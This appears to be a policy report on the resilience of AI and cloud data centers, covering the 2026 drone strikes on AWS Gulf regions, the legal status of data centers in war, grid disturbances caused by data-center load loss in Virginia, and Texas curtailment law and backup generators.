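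These accounts describe several days of serious inconvenience, but no deaths and no collapse of the banking system. They also contain little about AI. The damaged regions lost Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and run their own. But the reported harm came from outages in banking, payment and taxi apps, which mostly need ordinary servers and databases. The strikes are therefore good evidence for treating large cloud data centers as critical infrastructure, but much weaker evidence for giving frontier AI that status.

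### Why the spare sites were not enough

AWS designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, and the service did so on March 1. Customers who had spread their applications across zones stayed online. But the other two zones already showed signs of strain as customers leaving the damaged zone looked for servers there, and AWS warned those customers to expect delays.

The second failure was much worse. Errors spread through two services that many other AWS products depend on, the storage service and the DynamoDB database service. The third zone kept running, but nobody could start a new server there. The control panel that customers would have used to move their work elsewhere also broke down.

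Few customers prepare for losing two zones at once because it requires so many extra servers. Suppose an application needs 300 servers to run and is spread over three zones. To survive the loss of any one zone, it needs 150 servers in each, or 450 in total, which is 50 percent more than the original 300. To survive the loss of any two, it needs 300 in each, or 900 in total, which is triple the original number.

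Putting the spare servers in another country protects against a regional war at much lower cost. Zones in the same AWS region are close together so they can keep their data in sync, but this also puts them within range of the same drones. By March 2, AWS was telling customers to recover in other regions, "ideally in Europe." Customers in Bahrain had weeks to act on similar advice, and most moved before the second zone failed in April. Some of the rest lost data permanently.

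Some organizations, often banks and government agencies, cannot move certain records abroad because data residency rules require them to keep those records inside the country. These rules protect privacy and national control in peacetime, but in a war they can leave every copy within reach of the same enemy.

### The cost of duplicating AI

A bank's app runs on general-purpose servers, which AWS has in large numbers in every region. The bank can keep an up-to-date copy of its data abroad and rent most of the servers only when it needs them. A frontier model is harder to move, because a provider can't count on finding thousands of idle AI chips on the day of an attack.

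The American Security Project says that full protection requires duplicating the entire system, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and that about 1 percent of data center capacity is still available. It estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion more investment in AI computing by 2030 than companies currently plan, and $2 billion more in physical and cyber defenses. Both figures are rough because they draw on consultants' general estimates of demand and construction costs, but the gap between them is plausible, since guards and fences cost much less than a second set of chips.

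Some options cost less than an idle duplicate. A training run can stop and resume from a saved copy, so its chips could take over urgent work in an emergency. A hospital or ministry could also switch to a smaller model that needs less hardware, if its staff had already tested that model on the same job. Copying model weights to a second site costs very little, but it gives thieves another place to steal them.

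### The October 2025 outage and Volt Typhoon

An outage can be just as wide without any physical damage. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's software disrupted its Northern Virginia region for about 15 hours. Two copies of an automated program were updating the internet address records for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. One copy was delayed and installed an old set of addresses. The other then deleted that set as out of date, which left no addresses. Other software could no longer find the database, and the failure spread to services that relied on it. Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and several British banks had problems.

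The buildings, power and servers in Virginia were undamaged, so recovery took hours instead of months. Spare zones in the region were little help because they depended on the same address records. A smaller fault on November 11 and 12, 2026 stayed mostly within one zone in Tokyo. According to the AWS log, the fault blocked new servers and disrupted network changes for almost six hours but left existing servers running.

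Market concentration makes such faults matter more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the market, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*, which covers a congressional hearing held after the strikes. CyberScoop calls this a share of data centers, although the figure probably refers to cloud services. Customers get skilled engineers and sites on several continents, but thousands of customers can lose service on the same day. Using two providers reduces that risk but requires building and testing everything twice.

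An attacker can also disable a data center by attacking its suppliers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign, has broken into American power, water and transportation systems. Montgomery told Congress that the hackers intend to stay hidden until a crisis, then disrupt military logistics, cause panic and slow the American response. In February 2024 CISA reported that they had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations, including 13 gas pipeline operators, according to the American Security Project. The hackers spent ten months inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

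Volt Typhoon has not caused a known data center outage, so concern about it rests on a judgment about what China would do in a war. The concern is still reasonable because large data centers can use up to five million gallons of water a day, and many get it from local utilities with very few computer security staff. If a utility's pumps stop, a data center can lose cooling even if the company that runs it has fully secured its own buildings.

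Volt Typhoon is the strongest case here for a national system because no cloud company can search a town's water utility for foreign hackers, and the town may not know which data centers depend on the utility. Amazon, by contrast, could find and fix its own software fault.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Critical infrastructure status does not protect a data center under the law of armed conflict. The legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt set out the usual test in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security. A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. Any other building is a civilian object, and deliberately attacking it is illegal.

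Whether a data center is a lawful target depends on how the military uses or will use that particular building, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not make every Amazon site a target. A data center that runs military AI or processes intelligence would qualify, but not one that only stores personnel files for park rangers or only trained a model that the military later began using. Backup copies elsewhere do not protect a site that qualifies, but they reduce what the attacker gains by destroying it.

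*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. Translations of its stated reason differ. Just Security's version of the state television report gives the purpose as "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy operations, while The Intercept (2026) describes it as highlighting that role. The difference matters because an attacker must establish that a site is military before striking it, and must presume it is civilian if in doubt. Lawfare reports a firmer Iranian claim that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

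No public evidence confirms that claim. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud contractors to store its data in the United States or on its own premises. Klonowska and Schmitt think any military use of the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, since distance slows a model's responses. The strikes were illegal if the sites had no current or planned military use. If they had one, the public record is too thin to judge whether the strikes were legal. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) goes further and calls the strikes likely war crimes. The same test applies to the reported bombing of at least two data centers by US and Israeli forces on March 5.

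Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians, and governments disagree about how to treat them. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The American and Israeli view is that the whole building is a target if the military uses part of it, so an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count it. Under either view, trouble logging in to a bank account doesn't count as harm unless it leads to something physical, such as severe hunger.

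The law also requires militaries that rent the servers to take feasible steps to keep their operations from endangering civilians. That could mean using separate buildings or, where sharing is unavoidable, staying out of data centers that serve hospitals and banks. South Korea built a dedicated center for sensitive defense documents, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Israel has argued that commercial clouds offer computing that its own facilities cannot match. A government that uses them for its military gains capability but shifts some of the risk to its civilians.

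### What governments owe private owners

The US government defends domestic airspace but does not guarantee the safety of each private building. It sets physical security rules for cloud services that federal agencies buy. Commercial data centers that serve a power company or hospital fall under a mix of state laws, industry rules and voluntary guidelines. According to the American Security Project, federal law does not require background checks for everyone who works inside an AI data center.

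Responsibility for sites abroad is even less clear. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what Washington owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites in other countries, or who is liable if an attack disables them. The administration is encouraging companies to build such sites, so these questions will come up again. On March 11, Iran's Tasnim News Agency listed dozens of facilities in the region that it considered suitable targets, including data centers owned by Microsoft and Google.

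Leeds Beckett University (2026) considers whether Amazon could seek compensation as a foreign investor. Investment treaties commonly require the host government to take reasonable care to protect foreign property. A claim based on this duty would be hard to win against a country that was itself under attack.

### Counter-drone powers and security baselines

Data center owners in the United States have few legal ways to stop a drone. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and jamming its radio signal usually breaks communications law. Congress has exempted a few federal agencies and, in the defense authorization act for 2026, state and local police who complete federal training, but not private security guards.

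One proposal would let owners of critical infrastructure disable drones themselves. A more cautious version, in a 2022 White House plan, would let them buy approved equipment for federal officers or police to operate. That keeps decisions about force with public officials, but it works only if an officer is nearby, because a site may have a few minutes' warning of an attack drone at best.

The case against armed private protection is strong. A guard could mistake a news crew's drone for a weapon. Jamming can interfere with aircraft and emergency radios, and a missed shot could hit people or property. Even a successful shot may not save the site, since a drone that came down nearby damaged the Bahrain data center. Stopping a Shahed 136, the long-range explosive drone that Iran used in the UAE, is a job for national air defense, because equipment that works against a hobbyist's drone is unlikely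 to stop it.

Companies can reasonably handle detection, barriers, fire protection and the spacing of critical equipment. The American Security Project wants federal baselines for physical and cyber security, with stricter cyber rules for larger sites and more sensitive work. These baselines would not have stopped the drones in March, but they would help against more common threats such as breaches by insiders, which industry surveys cited in its paper find are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. Smaller operators would struggle most with the cost, and a badly written rule could push still more business to the three biggest providers.

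### What continuity of compute requires

Continuity of compute means that vital functions still have the computing they rely on during an attack or failure. Planning for it starts with identifying the functions and how long each can go without computing. An ambulance dispatch system might last only minutes and a payment system perhaps an hour, while a training run can wait for weeks. Government should pay for duplicate AI computing only for functions that can't wait long and that neither a person nor a simpler program can perform.

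Each vital function then needs a copy that the same attack cannot reach, and staff who practice switching to it. A warning alone is not enough, since some customers still had data in Bahrain when the second zone failed. Regulators would also have to decide in advance when banks and agencies may move protected records abroad, and to which countries.

AWS rationed computing in the UAE by limiting how many new servers customers could start. It restored storage and databases first because other services depended on them, and gave priority to the tools customers needed to leave the region. That was sensible engineering, but there is no mention in the public log of giving a hospital priority over a food delivery app. A company should not have to decide alone which customers come first, and it can't decide well without knowing which ones perform vital functions.

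Physical protection depends on similar preparation. The military needs to know which data centers matter most before it positions its air defenses. Fire departments need to agree with data center owners on a plan for cutting power and restoring it safely. Companies need a direct line to the authorities for reporting an attack, because 36 hours is too long for other likely targets to wait to learn that drones were involved.

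## The 2024 Virginia event: when data centers drop off the grid together

Data centers in northern Virginia have grown large enough to disturb the power grid. On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, disconnected from the grid after a fault on a single power line. The data centers switched to backup power as their owners intended. This put everyone else on the grid at risk, because grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power plant and had never lost that much demand after a fault.

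The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review from January 2025, gives the sequence of events to the millisecond.

### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrestor, a device that protects against surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Nearby voltage fell to less than half its normal level. Protective equipment cut off the line within 42 milliseconds, and voltage recovered.

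Many line faults clear by themselves, so utilities often set a line to switch back on automatically, which engineers call reclosing. The utility had set this line to try three times at each end. Because the arrestor had failed permanently, each attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage.

| Seconds after the first dip | Length of dip (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | The arrestor fails |
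| 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reclose together |
| 15.9 | 58 | One end tries again |
| 21.3 | 50 | The other end tries again |
| 76.2 | 66 | The first end makes its last attempt |
| 81.7 | 59 | The other end makes its last attempt |

The dips lasted about a third of a second in total, and the utility's equipment cleared each one properly. The data centers themselves, not the utility's equipment, disconnected the 1,500 megawatts.

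### Why the load stayed away for hours

Servers cannot tolerate even a brief dip in voltage, so data centers put an uninterruptible power supply between them and the grid. Most of these systems use batteries, which take over instantly when voltage drops. When the voltage recovers, the equipment normally returns the servers to grid power automatically and almost at once. Other data centers use a spinning flywheel that powers the servers while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch those systems back to grid power by hand.

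Data center owners told NERC about another control, which counts voltage dips. NERC (2025) called it "3 strikes you're out" in slides for grid engineers. After a set number of dips in a set time, typically three within a minute, the data center moves to backup power and stays there until someone manually reconnects it to the grid.

On July 10, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts, or 84 percent of the total loss, dropped off at that moment and did not return for hours. NERC's text links the drop to the third reclosing attempt, but its timing table shows the third dip came when one end of the line made its second attempt.

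Neither the utility nor the data centers had done anything unusual. Reclosing a line restores service quickly after most faults, and a counter protects servers from a supply that keeps failing. But nobody had coordinated the two, so the utility's routine attempts to restore one line set off counters across the area.

Reconnecting data centers can also strain the grid, because demand could suddenly exceed generation if more than a thousand megawatts returned at once. The load came back without trouble in 2024, but NERC wants grid operators to agree with large customers in advance on how fast those customers may reconnect.

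### What a sudden loss of load does

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Generators across the eastern half of the country spin in step and produce alternating current at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. When demand suddenly falls, the turbines still receive the same steam or gas but meet less resistance. They speed up, and frequency rises until automatic controls reduce their power.

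Voltage rises too, mostly near the lost load. Voltage drops along heavily loaded lines, so utilities install capacitors to raise it. When the load disappears, the capacitors push voltage too high. On July 10 voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch some capacitors off. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled back to 60 in about four minutes. NERC concluded that neither rise had endangered the grid.

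### Estimating a 5-gigawatt loss

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a bigger loss would do. NERC did not report the frequency just before the event, so suppose it was exactly 60 hertz:

- The grid's response was 1,500 megawatts ÷ 0.047 hertz, or about 32,000 megawatts per hertz.
- A loss of 5,000 megawatts would raise frequency by 5,000 ÷ 32,000, or about 0.16 hertz, to 60.16 hertz.

A loss of 5,000 megawatts is now plausible. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) lists maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts for the two clusters of data centers in northern Virginia, though they do not peak at the same time. The predicted frequency is also tolerable. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, has drafted rules under which data centers would operate normally up to 61.2 hertz (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM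 LCL Ride-through Requirements*).

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed starting frequency, which normally varies by a few hundredths of a hertz. If the frequency started at 59.98 hertz that evening, the same method predicts a rise of 0.22 hertz instead of 0.16. A larger disconnection in July 2026, of about 3,800 megawatts, raised the frequency to a peak of 60.092 hertz, which implies a rise of only 0.12 hertz for a 5,000-megawatt loss.

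The response may not stay proportional either. Generators already running at their minimum cannot reduce their output further, and the mix of generators changes with the hour and the season. Rising voltage can also disconnect more equipment and increase the loss. The estimate cannot be used to predict voltage, which is the more immediate danger. Losing 5,000 megawatts in two neighboring counties would strain the local lines far more than losing the same amount spread across the whole East.

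Texas has less room for error because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a smaller grid, largely separate from the rest of the country, with fewer generators to absorb each shock. ERCOT has found in its studies that the grid can lose at most about 2,600 megawatts of load at once if frequency is to stay below 60.4 hertz. That works out to 6,500 megawatts per hertz, about a fifth of the eastern figure. By the same rough method, a 5,000-megawatt loss would push frequency in Texas to nearly 60.8 hertz. Even the 3,800 megawatts that left the Virginia grid in July 2026 would have exceeded the Texas limit by almost half.

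### Power swings from AI training

A data center can disturb the grid without disconnecting. In AI training, thousands of chips calculate at once and then all pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. A data center that handles many unrelated jobs has a steadier load because the jobs peak at different times.

E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reports that dozens of scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that these swings can "cause physical damage" to grid equipment. Their timing matters as well as their size, because generators and transmission lines have natural rates of oscillation. A load that pulses near one of those rates can build up a much larger disturbance, just as small, well-timed pushes send a playground swing higher.

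NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes significant oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. According to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, has pointed to events in Virginia and Texas in which large data center loads "responded to, and amplified, grid instability."

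An attacker could exploit the same physics without breaking into a utility, by taking control of the software that assigns work in several large data centers and making their power use rise and fall together. A grid operator would see the change in demand but not the reason for it. The attack is hypothetical and would require deep access to one very large company or several smaller ones. The most dependable defense is electrical equipment that limits how fast a site's power use can change and that the workload software cannot override.

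### Larger losses since 2024

About 1,500 more megawatts dropped off in the same part of Virginia on February 17, 2025, according to PJM. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* reports that NERC counted two data center disconnections of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more of over 100 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines behave similarly, and in January NERC (2026) published a separate review of how they respond to voltage dips.

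The largest disconnection in PJM's history came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. A wire pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. Equipment at the local utility, Dominion Energy, again cleared the fault properly and tried to reclose the line. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. The loss of that load raised voltage so much that data centers drawing another 1,099 megawatts did the same.

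Those two amounts add up to more than 4,000 megawatts, while PJM and Dominion put the total at 3,800 to 3,900. Either way, PJM lost nearly 4 percent of its demand in about a minute. It brought the imbalance back within permitted limits in nine minutes, and the data centers reconnected within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024.

In August, PJM reported no significant effects on reliability. When it asked for new rules in November, PJM (2026) said that such transfers "posed serious threats" to the grid. The stronger wording suited a request for new powers, but the second wave of departures supports it, because those data centers were reacting to a disturbance that other data centers had caused, which is how a cascading failure starts.

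### From alerts to mandatory rules

In 2024 NERC had no authority over the data centers. Congress made NERC's standards enforceable in 2005, but they applied to the companies that generate and transmit power, and data centers counted as ordinary customers.

NERC first issued an alert in September 2025 that recommended better planning for large loads. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures, and NERC (2026) acknowledged that their planning studies had not predicted the disconnections. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued its most serious kind of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It listed seven "essential actions," including collecting data centers' protective settings, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. NERC did not send the alert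 to data centers. Grid companies had to report their progress by August 3 but faced no penalty for not doing the work.

On July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made the work compulsory. It ordered NERC to submit by December 31 standards for "computational loads" and rules for registering them, and to submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026).

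The draft standards NERC (2026) released for comment in August cover connection studies, operating data, communications and the monitoring of disturbances. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, whereas NERC's spring proposal for registration had started at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The higher threshold spares smaller companies the paperwork, but ten 40-megawatt sites with identical settings can drop off together just as one 400-megawatt campus can.

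NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards omit the most important requirement, a minimum level of ride-through. Ride-through is a facility's ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. PJM expects NERC to add this requirement in 2027. Until then, the rules vary by region and utility, as Egan and Choi's comparison shows.

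| Organization | What it asks of data centers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Return to more than 90 percent of earlier power use within two seconds after voltage recovers (September draft) | Filed with FERC on November 16; proposed start January 16, 2027 |
| ERCOT | The same two-second recovery | In force since August 1, 2026, with exemptions for many older sites |
| MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest | Recovery within one second | Draft in September |
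| Dominion | Stay connected through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each | Utility requirement |
| AEP, a utility in the PJM region | Stay connected through at least two voltage disturbances in a row | Utility requirement |

Dominion's rule closely matches what happened in 2024. Under AEP's rule, a data center could tolerate two dips, disconnect at the third and still comply, so it could drop off in a repeat of the Virginia event. ERCOT exempts sites that were already operating or approved to connect by November 14, 2025, and those with earlier signed agreements. PJM's proposal is much stronger than ERCOT's because it would give existing sites a year to comply, and PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of these loads.

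### Objections and engineering fixes

Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, supports better ride-through but acknowledges its drawbacks in a personal commentary for POWER Magazine. Savalia writes that switching to batteries costs an operator nothing, while a rack of servers that loses power "costs everything." Riding through a disturbance lets it travel further into the building. Some sites need only new settings, but others need changes to firmware that manufacturers never meant customers to adjust, or a redesign that takes years. Some existing equipment cannot ride through disturbances at all.

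Operators would also have to provide protective settings and fault records, and run tests that raise and lower voltage by 10 percent while the computers are working. In return, Savalia wants utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, because data center engineers cannot coordinate with a sequence they have never seen.

These are good reasons to give older sites time, but they do little to justify keeping the dip counters, which caused most of the 2024 loss and which Savalia also wants to retire. A battery has to carry the servers for less than a tenth of a second during a 66-millisecond dip. The site could then return to the grid automatically and stay off longer only if voltage stayed low. Utilities can help by changing how often and how quickly lines near large data centers reclose.

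Batteries can also smooth the swings in power demand from AI training by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they all start again. This is more demanding than standing by for an outage, so existing backup batteries may not be suitable. Software can reduce the swings more cheaply by staggering when groups of chips start and stop, but it offers no protection if an attacker controls it.

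Planners already have a way to encourage operators to disclose their sites' settings. Under ERCOT's guidance, planners who are unsure of a site's settings should assume that it will disconnect if voltage falls below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and will not reconnect. An operator who can document better performance gets a more favorable model.

### What responders must see, and who holds the data

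Operators cannot stop a disconnection that takes milliseconds, so the settings have to be right beforehand. Operators also need live information, held by several kinds of company, to prevent a second wave, reconnect the load in sequence and tell a broken wire from an attack.

| What responders need to know | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Frequency, voltage and total demand | Grid operators and utilities |
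| Which line failed, and when it will try to reclose | The utility |
| Which sites are on backup power, and when they plan to return | Data center operators |
| What makes each site switch to backup | Data center operators and their equipment suppliers |
| Whether a power swing comes from normal work | The AI or cloud company, which may only rent the building |

Data center operators have typically had no duty to share data on sharp power swings, according to E&E News. NERC's proposed standards on operating data and disturbance monitoring should give grid operators some of that data.

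Organizations that already exchange data can still disagree about what happened. Two weeks after the July 2026 event, PJM's figures showed nearly all the load gone by 7:56:45, while Dominion's log showed the second wave at 7:57:40. The 55-second difference matters because the whole event took about a minute. Synchronized recorders at the data centers would resolve the discrepancy.

Electricity has had critical infrastructure status for decades, but that status has not filled these gaps. FERC and NERC are getting the information through electricity law, which lets them set binding rules for anyone whose equipment can destabilize the grid. But their rules cover a site's electrical behavior, and an investigator who suspected sabotage would also need to know what the chips were doing. Only the company running the workload could provide that information, and the grid operator may not know which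 company that is.

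## Texas's curtailment law and the use of data centers' backup generators

When a power grid runs short of electricity, its operators first call on spare power plants, buy emergency supplies and pay some customers to use less. If that fails, they declare Energy Emergency Alert 3, the highest of three alert levels, and order utilities to cut firm load, meaning customers who never agreed to lose power, so that the rest of the grid can keep running. Utilities usually rotate these blackouts among neighborhoods and try to spare hospitals and other vital users.

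Deciding which customers to spare from power cuts takes preparation. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, utilities cut power to natural gas facilities whose owners had not registered them as critical. This reduced the gas supply to power plants and worsened the electricity shortage.

AI data centers make it harder to decide whose power to cut in a shortage because one campus can use as much power as a city. Critical infrastructure status is normally a reason to protect a customer's supply, but grid operators want data centers to be among the first to give theirs up.

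### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) sets connection standards for new or expanded sites that would use more than 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission may lower. It also gives ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, several ways to curtail customers (make them use less power) through orders or agreements.

| Measure | Customers it covers | When ERCOT can use it |
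|---|---|---|
| Cut off supply | Those connected directly to high-voltage lines after 2025, with exceptions for critical industrial and gas facilities | When utilities have to cut firm load |
| Run backup generators or use less | New large sites whose generators can carry at least half their demand | After it has used nearly all the emergency services it buys on the market |
| Pay for reductions | Sites of 75 megawatts or more that do not already cut back when prices rise or sell similar services | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |
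| Shut down a site that shares a connection with an existing power plant | New large sites, under conditions that the commission sets | During an actual or expected emergency |

The backup generators in the table's second row cannot send power to the grid, but they can power the data center so that it stops drawing from the grid. A 100-megawatt site that runs on its own generators leaves 100 megawatts for everyone else. The law does not let owners break pollution limits when they run the generators.

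Texas's exception for critical industrial customers covers only industrial sites that would themselves become dangerous in an outage, so a data center that supports a distant hospital would probably not qualify. Federal designation of AI as critical infrastructure would not change that, because state law defines the exception.

Developers must also tell their utility about backup generators, and the utility passes the details to ERCOT. Developers must disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead them to drop this one, which helps planners avoid building lines for data centers that never open there. Customers' sensitive information stays confidential.

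The commission took more than a year to turn much of this into rules. In September 2026 it adopted connection standards that were weaker than its March proposal. They dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start operating (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). In November its staff proposed a standard contract that would make customers pay the full cost of their connection equipment. Comments on the contract are due on December 14.

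Customers can also volunteer to let ERCOT cut their power use when nearby power lines reach their limits, under a process ERCOT created that is described in Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). This could let a data center connect where the grid cannot yet serve it at full power at all hours.

### Thirty minutes to shut down

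An early dispute under the law concerned an AI data center that the developer Crusoe planned with Google in the Texas Panhandle. The 260-megawatt site would share a grid connection with a 265.5-megawatt wind farm and another Crusoe data center of about the same size. The commission's order of July 24, 2026, requires the new site to disconnect completely within 30 minutes in an emergency, without payment, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*.

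The developers called this double counting. With both data centers under such orders, ERCOT could switch off 525.5 megawatts of demand behind a wind farm that produces about half as much. The commission replied that shutting down only one data center would let the other absorb the wind power.

The commission is right on a windy day. If the wind farm is at full output and only the first data center shuts down, the second can take 260 of the 265.5 megawatts, leaving 5.5 for the grid. If both shut down, the grid gets all 265.5 megawatts. On a still day there is no wind power to release, so the order only reduces demand. This strengthens the developers' argument that this part of the law was meant only to replace the generation that a data center takes from the grid.

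Data center companies also warned that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the companies had accepted in exchange for a faster connection, though it told ERCOT to give an hour's notice when feasible. The commission's conditions apply to the whole site, regardless of what the chips are being used for.

### The governor's halt on new connections

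On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit data centers seeking a grid connection and to connect no more until the audit was finished. Large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). ERCOT postponed its study of the first group of projects and stopped letting new data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power.

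The halt has large exceptions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three: sites under construction that already have approval to connect, sites that generate all their own power, and sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid.

Many of the requests will never become data centers. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from the first study and put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Even the top tier equals almost three-quarters of the state's record demand, so the problem remains without the speculative projects.

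Abbott also halted environmental permits in September, and the state lifted that halt in mid-November. As of November 28, there was no public sign that the grid halt had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

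The audit also shows that developers disclose little when they have a choice. Abbott wrote that regulators must deny any project that failed to comply, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. Ninety-five percent of projects answered a survey of more than 250 questions. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers on power, water, noise and location. By December 3, only six projects had indicated they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

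ERCOT now plans to publish each site's county instead of its exact coordinates. That is a sensible compromise, since a public map of the exact sites would also help an attacker. Grid operators and emergency planners still need the exact locations.

### Backup generators in Winter Storm Fern

Senate Bill 6 was still taking effect when Winter Storm Fern approached Texas in January 2026. On January 22, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators across the country to prepare to use backup generators at data centers and other large facilities. The Energy Department estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation was unused nationwide, according to the American Public Power Association.

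Wright relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary temporarily direct how the electricity system operates in an emergency. Since 2015, these orders have been able to override environmental permits, subject to renewal every 90 days, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026).

ERCOT applied for an order and received one on January 24. Under the order, ERCOT could have backup generators run only as a last resort, during the highest alert level or just before declaring it, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page. The order exempted hospitals, 911 centers, water systems and defense sites, according to FOX 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026). Orders for PJM and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas followed on January 26. ERCOT's order expired on the night of January 27.

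The department named a very large capacity but has not shown how much of it ran. Its overview of data center policy, *Powering America's AI Future*, says that several grid operators requested and received orders but gives no figure for their use. In Texas, possibly none of the capacity ran. FOX 4 reported that the grid was operating normally on January 25, and ERCOT could use the order only when it had almost run out of other options.

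Backup generators at data centers also address only one cause of blackouts. They free up power when the grid is short of it, but they cannot help a neighborhood whose power lines have come down under ice, as Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* points out.

The legal basis for such orders looks solid during a storm but weaker if the orders become routine. The department has used the same power to keep old coal plants open, and a federal appeals court struck down one of those orders, for a Michigan plant, ruling that the department had exceeded its authority. The department still issued a seventh order for the plant in November, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Unlike the original coal plant orders, the January order for Texas came at the grid operator's request, and it lasted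 only a few days.

Summer use could be harder to defend. During a heat wave in July, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to switch to backup generators so that households could run their air conditioners (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Hot weather returns every year, and a measure that grid operators expect to need every year should be authorized by a permanent law.

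Pollution is the main objection to using the generators often. Most of them burn diesel and emit nitrogen oxides and soot, and air permits usually limit how many hours they can run because regulators expect them to run rarely. In a dense cluster of data centers, hundreds of engines could start at once near people's homes. The objection is weaker in a severe freeze, when a long blackout can kill people, than in a heat wave, when nitrogen oxides help form smog. Texas law keeps pollution limits in force in both, but a federal order can set them aside.

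### Diesel for a 1-gigawatt campus

Fuel limits how long backup generators can help. Diesel Service & Supply, a generator dealer, publishes a chart in which a 2,000-kilowatt diesel generator burns 141.9 gallons an hour at full load. For a campus that draws a constant 1 gigawatt, or 1 million kilowatts:

- Each gallon produces 2,000 ÷ 141.9, or about 14.1 kilowatt-hours.
- The campus burns 1,000,000 ÷ 14.1, or about 71,000 gallons an hour.
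- Over 48 hours it burns 71,000 × 48, or about 3.4 million gallons.

The rate is plausible. A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of energy, so the generator would convert about 35 percent of it into electricity.

The campus would need at least 500 such generators, not counting spares. If a tanker truck carries 9,000 gallons, replacing the fuel would take about 380 deliveries, or one every seven or eight minutes for two days. Running the generators for a week would take almost 12 million gallons.

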